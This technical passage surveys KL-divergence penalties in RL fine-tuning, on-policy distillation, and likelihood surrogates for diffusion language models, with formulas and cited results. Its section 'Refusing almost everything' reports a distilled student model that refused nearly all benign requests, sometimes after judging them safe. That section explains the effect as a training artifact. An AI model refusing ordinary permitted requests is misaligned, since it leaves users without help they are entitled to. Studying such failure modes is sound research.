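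Measurements that Shah and colleagues made during training provide more direct evidence. The forward divergence from the starting model stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, as one would expect if k3 limits the forward divergence. The policy trained with k3 also kept more entropy, so its next tokens were less predictable. Shah and colleagues do not think either result explains the difference in accuracy.

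### Why k3 in the loss still trains stably

Using k3 in the loss gives the wrong gradient for the stated objective, but it still pulls the policy toward π_ref at every position. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why training remains stable.

The pull can be uneven, however. Suppose π_ref gives a token a probability of 10% and the current policy has reduced it to 0.01%. Then w is 1,000, and when the policy produces the token, k3 multiplies ∇log π by −999. The correct factor is log(0.001), about −6.9. The average over many samples is still the forward-KL gradient, but it is made up of rare, very large contributions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, reports that such unbounded weights cause noisy updates that degrade the samples and destabilize later training.

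The problem grows if software computes k3 for a whole response instead of each token. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a log-probability 0.01 lower under π than under π_ref, then w for the whole response is exp(10), or about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) avoids the exponential by using k2 on whole responses. In its Sudoku experiment, k2 trained stably and reached the highest reward, while the reward with k1 in the loss fluctuated and then fell to zero. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to trace their answers to retrieved evidence, also replaced k3 with k2 in GRPO and reports more stable training and better results.

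### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy μ, the average of w is no longer 1. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the average of k3 over tokens from an older policy estimates neither the forward nor the reverse divergence.

The configurations nevertheless behave very differently on stale samples. k2 and k3 are zero when π and π_ref assign a token the same probability and positive otherwise, so a loss made from either is still minimized at π = π_ref, whichever policy generated the responses. k1 has no such minimum, because its average over samples from μ, the policy that generated the data, equals a constant minus KL(μ‖π). Lowering that average moves π away from μ without limit, regardless of π_ref.

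Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. The policy that generated responses was up to 5, 10 or 20 steps behind the one being trained. Where training was unstable without a penalty, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable, but k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward did not. On mathematics problems with a lag of up to 10 steps, k1 in the reward again gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss, although none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient on stale samples.

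*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects for staleness by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio π/π_old before differentiating. This also repairs the direction of the divergence, because the derivative now acts on the ratio as well as on k3:

∇[(π/π_old) · k3] = (π/π_old) · (k3 + 1 − w) · ∇log π = (π/π_old) · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π.

The unbounded w cancels, and the factor of −999 becomes −6.9 times the importance ratio. The correction applies only to each token's own divergence, so it does not restore the missing effect on later tokens.

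Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, study a loss that needs no importance ratio. It applies the square in k2 to the whole objective instead of the penalty alone:

½ · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z)².

The expression in brackets is log(π/π*), so on current samples the average gradient equals that of KL(π‖π*), which has the same optimum as the stated objective. On older samples the gradient differs, but the minimum is still π* if the samples cover every response that π* can produce and the network can represent π*. Nobody can compute Z exactly, so software estimates log Z from the group of responses to a prompt.

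According to Fawkes and Hartford, the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models were trained with a version of this loss that replaces π_ref with the policy that generated the responses. This loss limits how far each round of training moves the model, but not how far it ends up from the original model. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(10 · r/β), up to a constant, the same as one round with a β ten times smaller.

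Fawkes and Hartford also show that every f-divergence, a family that includes both KL divergences, has a loss with the right gradient on current samples and the right minimum on older ones. For the forward divergence, their formula gives k3 applied to log(π/π*), so a forward penalty can be a deliberate choice. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers both divergences and labels each correctly, with a k3-type loss for the forward one and half the squared log-ratio for the reverse.

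### Repairs from 2026

A simple repair is to multiply the estimate by a factor that equals 1 but has a non-zero derivative. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses π/sg(π), where the software treats sg(π) as fixed. Multiplying k3 by this factor gives the estimator K3++, and multiplying sg(k1) by it gives K4. Both have the correct average value and average gradient for a token's own divergence. For any single sample, their derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, the same as for k2, so on current samples all three produce the same update and differ only in value.

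Sampling noise remains because each estimate relies on the one token that the policy sampled. The software could sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, but storing 130,000 or more probabilities per position takes a lot of memory. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average where that average is available. Zhang and Ba compromise by computing the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and sampling one more token to represent the rest. Adding the two parts gives the right value but a biased gradient, which moves probability from the likely tokens to the unlikely ones. A correction term with a value of zero removes this bias for any k.

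Even with the right formula, the computed value can be wrong when π and π_ref are nearly equal. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, traces this to rounding. If the log-ratio for a token is 0.0001, k3 should be about 0.000000005, but 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so computing w − 1 − log w directly can lose the result entirely. Expanding k3 as a series around a log-ratio of zero avoids the subtraction. Amos did not measure the effect on training, and early in a run the gradient of the reward may well outweigh such errors.

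Restoring the effect on later tokens is harder in GRPO. Shah and colleagues got their best results with k1 in the reward, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty in the reward made GRPO collapse on all three models tested. This is likely because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which Shah and colleagues did not do. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Two correct answers with penalties of 0.001 and 0.002 then get advantages of +1 and −1, however small β is. Yao and colleagues show more generally that normalizing the combined reward changes the arcsine objective instead of adding a separate KL term to it.

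Their method, FRPO, computes advantages from the original rewards, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and the later ones. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, where a model passes a problem if at least one of 16 answers is correct.

| Penalty | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
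| In the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| In the reward, before normalization | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO helped the largest model considerably, but the ordinary loss did better on the 4-billion-parameter model, mainly because of results on the two AIME problem sets. Yao and colleagues use k1 for the sum because k3 is never negative, so summing it would penalize every earlier token, including those that led to harmless continuations.

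Zhang and Ba argue that when responses are long and rewards are reliable, a token should not be penalized for divergence later in the response. Such a penalty may cause difficulties because it is noisy. If the log-ratios vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum over 4,000 tokens is about 63 times that of a single log-ratio. When Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with its token-level k3 loss. WARP is a complete training method rather than only a penalty, so its penalty may not explain the lower score. Shah and colleagues, who found whole-response penalties better, limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

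The search experiments are also the clearest case of a biased penalty doing better. Zhang and Ba replaced the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, which raised GRPO's average accuracy to 34.8%. When they also replaced k3 with the estimator based on the most likely tokens, accuracy rose to 36.4% for the reverse divergence and 42.3% for the forward one. The reverse divergence reached 42.5% only when they added a term that moves probability from likely to unlikely tokens. The forward penalty kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training, and the added term has a similar purpose. For this task, the extra variety apparently helped more than an unbiased gradient of the reverse divergence.

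## Is matching a teacher token by token the same as matching its whole answers?

Most KL penalties ignore how a token affects later ones. This matters more in on-policy distillation, where the divergence is the whole objective. Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like a better one, the teacher. In its older form, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using this method. In a variant called self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution.

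The sequence-level objective is to minimize

KL(π‖π_T) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_T(y|x))],

where π_T is the teacher and the average is over the student's own responses. This is a case of the stated objective. With β = 1 and the reward log(π_T/π_ref), J equals −KL(π‖π_T), so the optimal policy π* is the teacher. The token-level objective instead compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a response and adds up the divergences, treating the response as fixed text.

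### The same value, different gradients

Write s_t for the prompt and the tokens before position t. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_T) = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_T(·|s_t))].

The sequence-level and token-level objectives therefore have the same value for every student when both use the reverse divergence. They also share an optimum if the student can match the teacher after every prefix. Their gradients differ because the token-level one omits each token's effect on later positions. Both updates have the form

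Σ_t (Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) · log(π_T(y_k|s_k)/π(y_k|s_k))) · ∇log π(y_t|s_t).

Setting γ = 1 gives the exact sequence-level gradient, while γ = 0 keeps only each token's own log-ratio. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) describes γ = 0 as the usual practice. Zhang describes values in between as a biased compromise.

The usual argument for γ = 0 is that it reduces noise. Zhang cites bounds by Fu and colleagues in which the worst-case variance grows with the fourth power of response length for the sequence-level estimate and with the square for the token-level one. By this argument, developers with unlimited samples should prefer the exact gradient, but *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that the exact gradient has a bias of its own, which more samples cannot remove.

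### The future agreement bias

Let c be a prefix, and let D(c) be the reverse divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over everything that follows it. Separating the next token v from the rest gives

D(c) = Σ_v π(v|c) · (log(π(v|c)/π_T(v|c)) + D(c, v)),

where D(c, v) is the divergence that remains once v has joined the prefix. Differentiating this expression shows that a step of sequence-level training changes the logit of v in proportion to

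π(c) · π(v|c) · [log(π_T(v|c)/π(v|c)) − D(c, v) + D(c)].

The log-ratio raises the probability of tokens that the student gives too little probability. The term −D(c, v) favours tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher almost never produces those tokens. Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias. In the token-level update with the reverse divergence, the bracket contains only the log-ratio and the divergence between the next-token distributions.

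They also prove that the sequence-level update equals a token-level update toward a distorted teacher, whose probabilities are proportional to

π_T(v|c) · exp(−D(c, v)).

This has the same form as π*, with the teacher as the reference policy, −D(c, v) as the reward and β = 1. The distortion disappears only when D(c, v) is the same for every next token. The student therefore tends to match the teacher at later positions before it does at early ones.

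### An exponential delay

Strauss and colleagues prove how harmful this can be in a navigation task. A student walks down a binary tree of depth L, choosing A or B at each level, and succeeds only if it always chooses A. The teacher chooses A with probability 1 − exp(−L) at the root and everywhere below a first A, but chooses at random after a first B. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere, so it already matches the teacher after a first B. After a first A, the two disagree at every remaining level, and the total divergence grows with L².

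One sequence-level update then makes the student choose B almost every time. With L = 15, a learning rate of 1 and a teacher that errs once in 10,000 choices, the formula above gives A a probability of about one in 8 billion after this update. The student now almost never visits the left side of the tree, and the factor π(c) makes its updates there tiny, so it hardly learns the behaviour that would reduce the disagreement after A. Strauss and colleagues prove that sequence-level training needs at least exp(Ω(L²)) updates to reach a high success rate, where Ω(L²) means at least a constant times L². Token-level training never lowers the probability of A at the root and needs only on the order of L · log L updates.

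The proof assumes exact gradients and a student with separate adjustable logits for every prefix. In an experiment with a small Transformer and L = 15, sequence-level training still made the wrong first choice and learned in the reversed order, but it corrected the mistake within the 300 training steps. A Transformer shares parameters across prefixes, and its optimizer, Adam, enlarges small updates, so the exponential delay does not necessarily carry over to real models.

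### Refusing almost everything

Refusals are short and formulaic, while helpful answers are longer and can continue in many ways. The student's and teacher's predictions therefore have much less room to differ once a refusal has begun. To test whether this matters, Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher on about 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. Half the requests were harmful and half benign, and the prompts included an instruction to refuse unsafe ones.

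The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of them, along with nearly all the harmful ones. Token-level training moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's on both kinds of request, with all three divergences tested. The results held over three runs per method and on held-out prompts, and the same over-refusal appeared with a Gemma student and teacher. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering only delayed the over-refusal, and the student sometimes refused even after reasoning that the request was safe.

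A small disagreement per token is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 at every token, a refusal has 50 tokens, and a helpful answer has 500. The remaining divergence is about 1 after the start of a refusal and about 10 after the start of an answer. The distortion turns a teacher that refuses 17.5% of the time into one that refuses 99.94% of the time.

If the student is too small ever to close that gap, the distortion is permanent, and refusing is the best way to minimize the sequence-level divergence. The experiment doesn't show whether the over-refusal was a temporary stage of training or the objective's optimum for this student. Either way, computing the stated objective's gradient more accurately made the model worse, and the approximation worked better because it omits the future terms.

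The same bias may explain the repetitive or very short outputs that Gu and colleagues observed with their early form of sequence-level on-policy distillation for language models. Both models tend to continue a repetition once it has begun, and ending a response leaves no further tokens on which they could differ. Token-level training can also produce repetition, since the teacher barely penalizes the student for continuing text that is already repetitive, but it doesn't reward the student for starting to repeat.

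### When the exact gradient does better

The future agreement bias helps if the responses it favours are good. According to Strauss and colleagues, this is the case when the task has several solutions and one of them begins with a prefix after which the student and teacher agree and usually succeed. In the tree task, if every path that starts with B also counts as a success, sequence-level training succeeds after one update, while token-level training takes longer as the tree gets deeper.

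They confirmed this with arithmetic problems that a model could solve directly or pass to a calculator. The prompt said that solving directly was preferable, and the teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its responses. The student trained at the sequence level called it almost every time and answered nearly all problems correctly, so it beat the teacher by failing to imitate it. Token-level students used the calculator less and were much less accurate. In the tree task, such an advantage is temporary, because the objective is still best met by matching the teacher, and the success rate can fall as the student gets closer to doing so.

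In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that token-level training can also converge to a worse policy. In their example, the teacher chooses the first token from a, b and c with equal probability. The student can match the teacher perfectly after b or c, but after a the divergence cannot fall below log 2. Only b earns a reward. Token-level training leaves the first choice uniform, so the average reward is 1/3. Sequence-level training halves the weight of a, so the probabilities of a, b and c after normalization are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and the average reward rises to 2/5.

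Which method gets the higher reward depends on which token is rewarded. If the token *a* were rewarded instead, token-level training would still get 1/3, but sequence-level training would get only 1/5. The example still shows that the token-level update can miss the optimum of the sequence-level objective when the student cannot match the teacher. Token-level training ends with a divergence from the teacher of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the exact gradient.

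### Several teachers

Developers also use distillation to combine several specialized models into one. No student can match all the teachers when they disagree, so the dependence on later tokens remains even at the optimum. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives that optimum for whole responses. Minimizing the average forward divergence, KL(π_T‖π), gives a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Minimizing the average reverse divergence gives their weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

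In one of their examples, an expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 chooses the correct first token, "a", 99% of the time. If it starts with "a", it chooses "a" again 99% of the time at each later position. If it starts with "b", it chooses at random from then on. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always chooses at random. The table extends the example to longer responses and adds the token-level optimum.

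| Response length | P(a) first, forward KL | P(a) first, reverse KL over whole responses | P(a) first, reverse KL token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 94.1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 40 tokens | 94.1% | 84.5% | 98.4% |
| 100 tokens | 94.1% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 200 tokens | 94.1% | 0.02% | 98.4% |

Neither teacher prefers b, but the two agree completely after b and disagree at every position after a. If the response is long enough, that agreement outweighs the expert's preference. The geometric mean also lets a misleading teacher suppress a correct response by giving it an extremely low probability, even if that teacher has a small weight. But if the expert is confident and the other teachers are uninformed rather than misleading, the geometric mean can protect the expert's knowledge better than the average does. Di and colleagues offer these results as possible explanations for the successes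 and failures of on-policy distillation, but they don't test them on language models.

### The choice of divergence

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, point out that with a sequence-level objective, the choice of divergence determines whose responses are used. The reverse divergence requires the student's responses, and the forward divergence requires the teacher's. A token-level loss can use either divergence with text from either model. Once the student is close to a teacher it can match, the choice of divergence hardly matters because the two have almost the same gradient.

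When the student and teacher are far apart, the divergence determines which tokens the student learns first. At a given prefix, a step on the forward divergence changes the logit of v in proportion to π_T(v) − π(v). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives this alongside the expression for the reverse divergence, which gives a step of

π(v) · [log(π_T(v)/π(v)) + KL(π‖π_T)].

Suppose the teacher gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50%, while the student gives one of them only 0.01%. The forward step for that token is 0.5, but the reverse step is only 0.0009 because it is multiplied by π(v), the student's probability for the token. The reverse step is this small even when the software sums over the whole vocabulary, so the cause isn't a shortage of samples. For a student with separate logits, Strauss and colleagues prove that the forward divergence is exponentially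 faster than the reverse at teaching tokens that the student initially almost never produces.

They tested this on code that called functions released after the student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The data covered 96 functions from 14 programming libraries. With the forward divergence, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did. It learned much more slowly with the reverse divergence alone, and was also slow with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

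The reverse divergence did as well or better on competition mathematics, where the students could already solve 13% and 23% of the problems. Its advantage grew as teacher size increased from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the forward divergence trains a small student to imitate reasoning it cannot carry out, while the reverse divergence reinforces solutions it can already produce.

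Moving toward a better teacher can also lower the reward at first. Agrawal and colleagues consider three answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and the teacher with 30%, 5% and 65%, so the teacher's average reward is higher (0.325 versus 0.275). A small step to reduce the reverse divergence, rescaled to account for how the parameters affect the probabilities, mostly moves probability from the middle answer to the worst one, so the reward falls. A similar step to reduce the forward divergence moves the student straight toward the teacher, and the reward rises.

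Their own method, DistIL, uses the forward cross-entropy and adds the future terms. With it, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% accuracy on science questions, compared with 73.0% for an earlier self-distillation method that used neither. Because the methods differ in both respects, the gain doesn't show that the future terms helped. Cross-entropy also includes the teacher's unpredictability, so training would still push a student that matched the teacher perfectly toward prefixes with predictable continuations.

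The divergence also affects how varied the student's answers are. Zucchet and Linderman prove that when a student is trained to convergence with the forward divergence, its average entropy exceeds its teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains between them. The reverse divergence usually lowers entropy, unless the teacher is too hard to imitate. In their experiments, which were single runs distilling larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the choice of divergence changed entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text did. Training on the student's own responses slightly raised entropy, so the reverse divergence, rather than on-policy sampling, accounts for the low entropy often seen in on-policy distillation.

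In self-distillation, the loss of variety can compound. A demonstration in the prompt makes the teacher's answers more uniform, the student copies them, and the next teacher comes from that student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds a bias toward common outputs in both the sequence-level and the token-level objective. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry experiments, entropy collapsed with the reverse divergence, but an intermediate divergence and a slowly changing teacher kept entropy stable.

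## What is optimized when the probability of an answer cannot be computed?

The losses described so far all need log π(y), the log-probability of a response, or the log-probabilities of its tokens. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so one pass over a finished text gives the exact probability of each token given the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead starts from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with tokens over several steps, often several at a time. This can make it much faster, and *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that such models have grown to 100 billion parameters. Nobody can compute log π(y) for these models, so preference and reinforcement losses need a surrogate for it.

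### Why the probability is out of reach

At each step, the network reads the partly masked text and gives separate token probabilities for each masked position. A sampler then selects which positions to fill. Suppose the answer to a prompt is either New York or Los Angeles. With both words masked, the network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. Once one word is filled in, the network gives the matching word 100%. A sampler that fills one position at a time produces "New York" half the time and never produces "New Angeles". A sampler that fills both positions at once draws the words independently, so it produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The probability of an answer therefore depends on the sampler as well as the network.

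If the sampler fills one position at a time in random order, the probability of an answer, π(y), is the average, over all orders, of the product of the token probabilities. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) points out that a text of n tokens has n! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten tokens. Computing the product for even one order takes many passes of the network, because each partly masked text along the way needs its own pass.

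### Mean-field probabilities and the evidence lower bound

The approximation that requires the least compute is to mask the whole response and multiply the probabilities that the network gives to each of its tokens. Zhao and colleagues used this mean-field approximation in d1, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models. It ignores any dependence between tokens. In the city example, it gives "New York" and "New Angeles" the same 25% probability. It would be exact for a sampler that filled in the whole response in one step, but such a sampler would write incoherent text.

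The evidence lower bound (ELBO) takes the dependence into account. Choose a number l between 1 and n at random, mask l random positions, and compute

(n/l) · Σ log p(y_i | the unmasked tokens),

where the sum runs over the masked positions. The ELBO, written L(y), is the average of this quantity over all choices of l and of positions. It equals the log-probability of y along one order of filling, averaged over all orders. The average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so L(y) ≤ log π(y). The gap between them is zero if every order gives the response the same probability, and it grows as the orders disagree.

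Software estimates the ELBO from a few random maskings. In the city example, a masking that hides one word of "New York" gives 2 · log 1 = 0, and a masking that hides both gives 2 · log 0.5 = −1.39, which is the mean-field value. The average, −0.69, is the correct log-probability, but neither estimate is correct by itself. Reinforcement learning losses turn log-probabilities back into probabilities, which can introduce bias even when the log-probability estimate is right on average. Here the two estimates become 1 and 0.25, and their average is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

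Even so, the ELBO is widely used. *LLaDA2.1* (2026), the report on a large open diffusion model, describes reinforcement learning with ELBO-based ratios for blocks of text. An earlier model in the series, LLaDA 1.5, used the ELBO in a version of DPO.

### How the gap can reverse a comparison

Suppose that a sampler chooses between two orders of filling with equal probability, and that two responses have these probabilities:

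| Response | First order | Second order | True probability | Probability implied by the ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 5.5% |

The model produces B more often than A, but the ELBO ranks A above B. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, its ELBO has no gap, and β = 1, then B's implied reward is 0.44 higher than A's, but 0.60 lower when computed from the ELBO. A DPO loss computed from the ELBO would therefore treat a correctly ordered pair as wrongly ordered.

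Reinforcement learning compares the same response under two policies. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, study this problem in robot control and note that the error cancels only if the gap stays the same. Written out,

ELBO ratio = true ratio · exp(old gap − new gap).

Suppose an update changes B's probabilities from 30% and 1% to 10% and 10%. The true probability falls from 15.5% to 10%, a ratio of 0.65, but the ELBO ratio is 1.83, so the software would record B as much more likely than before. For robot actions, which are continuous, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a generator whose steps can be reversed exactly, which makes the true ratio computable.

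The gap also distorts the direction of training. Since ∇L(y) = ∇log π(y) − ∇gap(y), multiplying by the advantage A gives

A · ∇L(y) = A · ∇log π(y) − A · ∇gap(y).

Training therefore narrows the gap for well-rewarded responses and widens it for badly rewarded ones. The widening is the bigger problem, because raising a lower bound far enough forces the true probability up, but lowering the bound doesn't force the true probability down. If B gets a poor reward, an update that moves it from 10% and 10% back to 30% and 1% reduces the ELBO's probability by 45%, even though B becomes 55% more likely. To address this weakness, Wang and colleagues introduced SPG in 2025, which uses both pessimistic and optimistic surrogates derived from bounds on the likelihood.

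Papers disagree about how large the gap is in real models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* calls the bound tight in practice, while Tang and colleagues call the gap non-negligible. Each relies on earlier work for its claim. In *d-TreeRPO*, Pan, Tao and colleagues object that existing estimates do not account for how far they are from the average over all decoding orders.

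### The Sudoku ablation

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* introduced ESPO (ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimization) in December 2025. Earlier methods had put each token's share of the ELBO into GRPO's token ratios. But that share does not give the probability of a token given the ones before it, because the network also reads unmasked tokens to the right. Only the sum over the whole response is a lower bound on a log-probability, that of the response. ESPO therefore computes one ratio for the whole response, exp((L_new(y) − L_old(y))/n), where L is the ELBO and n is the response's length in tokens. GSPO divides by length in the same way. The paper found the method practically unusable without this division.

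To test both choices, the researchers trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, on Sudoku puzzles in four ways:

| | Mean-field probabilities | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | Failed to learn effectively | Learned at first, then became unstable and collapsed |
| One ratio per response | Failed to learn effectively | Learned quickly and stably, with the highest reward |

The clearest result is that both mean-field versions failed, since Sudoku depends heavily on how the digits fit together. The paper attributes the difference between the ELBO versions to splitting the bound among tokens. However, the two versions have the same gradient on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is 1 and both average the same token terms. They differ only when training reuses the responses, and ESPO's main experiments used each batch for eight updates.

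The per-token version may have collapsed because the weight n/l amplifies noise, and not only because its terms lack a probabilistic meaning. If a masking hides one token out of 256, that token's log-probability gets a weight of 256. When the log-probability later rises by 0.05, the token's ratio becomes exp(12.8), or about 360,000, while the ratio for the whole response is only exp(0.05), or about 1.05.

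The paper compared KL estimators using the ELBO in place of the log-probability, and found that k2 did best and k1 collapsed. With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the estimate and its gradient had rare, extreme spikes. With k1, the estimated divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The paper attributes the collapse to k1's average gradient being zero. That is true for exact log-probabilities, but with the ELBO the average gradient is −E[∇gap], where the gap is the log-probability minus the ELBO. Minimizing k1 therefore widens the gap and lowers the estimate without bringing the policies closer. Reusing old responses would also lower the estimate. Because of the gap, the proof that k2 has the right gradient does not carry over to the ELBO either, and the experiment supports k2 mainly because k2 avoids the exponential in k3.

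ESPO raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on the number puzzle Countdown. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, from 75.9% to 82.0% on school problems and from 37.0% to 39.5% on competition problems. These runs used only two maskings to estimate each ELBO. In a test on programming tasks, using four maskings instead of one made training only about 60% slower, because generating the responses takes most of the time. On Sudoku, the model learned much faster with two or four maskings than with one, but on Countdown the number of maskings mattered less.

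### Noisy ratios and training collapse

When Zhong and colleagues trained all of a diffusion model's parameters using GRPO with estimated probability ratios, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps. They attribute this mainly to sampling noise. An error of 11.5 in the difference between two ELBO estimates multiplies the ratio by about 100,000, and they observed individual ratios of that size.

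PPO-style clipping does not remove all such errors. If a response has a negative advantage and its ratio is above 1 + ε, the objective leaves the ratio unclipped so that the policy can quickly undo a move in the wrong direction. When the ratio is high only because of noise, there is no such move to undo, but the response still produces a huge gradient. This update moves the policy further from the one that generated the responses, which makes later ratios more variable and more huge gradients likely.

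To prevent collapse, StableDRL clips every ratio regardless of the advantage and divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the group size. With these changes, training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps, and LLaDA reached 91.5% on Sudoku and 83.5% on Countdown. But noise in the ratios cannot be the only cause of collapse, since training also collapsed with a plain policy gradient that fixed every ratio at 1.

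*DARE* (2026), a software framework for aligning diffusion language models, compared several methods. The ELBO-based methods, including SPG, were more fragile than d1, which uses mean-field probabilities. They were especially fragile with few maskings, and one collapsed late in training on mathematics. This doesn't contradict the Sudoku result, because a model that learns little can also have a stable reward curve. *DARE* recommends improving the ELBO estimates rather than abandoning the approach. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance of the estimates by restricting the responses that the model explores and skipping redundant late refinement steps.

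### Distillation without a likelihood

Tang and colleagues argue that ELBO-based training suffers from two biases as well as noise. One is the gap, and the other comes from samplers that do not fill positions in random order. Popular samplers work block by block or keep the tokens the network is most confident about, so the distribution that produces the responses differs from the one the ELBO describes. In the example above, a sampler that always used the second order would produce B 1% of the time, so the ELBO's 5.5% would no longer be a lower bound.

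In ordinary language models, rounding causes a similar mismatch between training and inference, and even that can make training collapse. Tang and colleagues expect the larger mismatch in diffusion models to have the same effect and cite the collapse that Zhong and colleagues observed, but they did not measure how much either bias contributed to it.

Their method, guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), contains no likelihood ratio. It starts from the closed-form optimum of reward maximization with KL penalties and turns this into a target for the network's predictions on masked text. Let p(y|m) be the product of the network's probabilities for the hidden tokens of y, given a masked version m. The target, or teacher, is

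p*(y|m) ∝ p_old(y|m)^(1−β) · p_ref(y|m)^β · exp(ψ · A(y)),

where A(y) is the advantage and ψ sets the strength of the reward. The training loss is

(log(p_θ(y|m)/p_old(y|m)) − ψ · A(y))² + β · (log(p_θ(y|m)/p_ref(y|m)))².

A response with a positive advantage should become more likely by a fixed factor, and one with a negative advantage less likely. The loss is a regression, so it can use responses from any sampler. The loss omits the teacher's normalizing constant, which nobody can compute. A second version first subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the network's log-probabilities, which cancels the constant. The table gives average accuracy over three response lengths.

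| Model and task | ESPO | GDSD, constant omitted | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 71.8% | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 66.8% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 86.0% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 81.0% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, school mathematics | 82.4% | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, competition mathematics | 39.5% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| LLaDA-8B, programming (MBPP) | 42.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% |

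The largest gain, 19.6 points, is on Sudoku with Dream-7B. Tang and colleagues conclude from the LLaDA results that the constant is negligible in practice, but on Dream-7B the centred version scored 16 points higher on Countdown. The comparison also changes the whole loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the ELBO's bias. StableDRL kept the ELBO and reached similar accuracy with LLaDA on both puzzles, though under a different training setup.

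GDSD is also approximate, because the student network predicts masked tokens independently, while the teacher depends on the reward of the whole answer. If both words of a city's name are masked and only "New York" and "Los Angeles" earn a reward, the teacher makes those two pairs more likely and mixed pairs such as "New Angeles" less likely. No product of separate word probabilities can do that, so the student cannot fully match the teacher on heavily masked text.

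### Rewarding the denoising steps

Another approach avoids the probability of the final text altogether. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, treat generation as a decision process in which each state is a partly masked text and each action fills some positions. Write x_t for the text with t steps remaining, so that x_0 is the response y. The policy gradient is then

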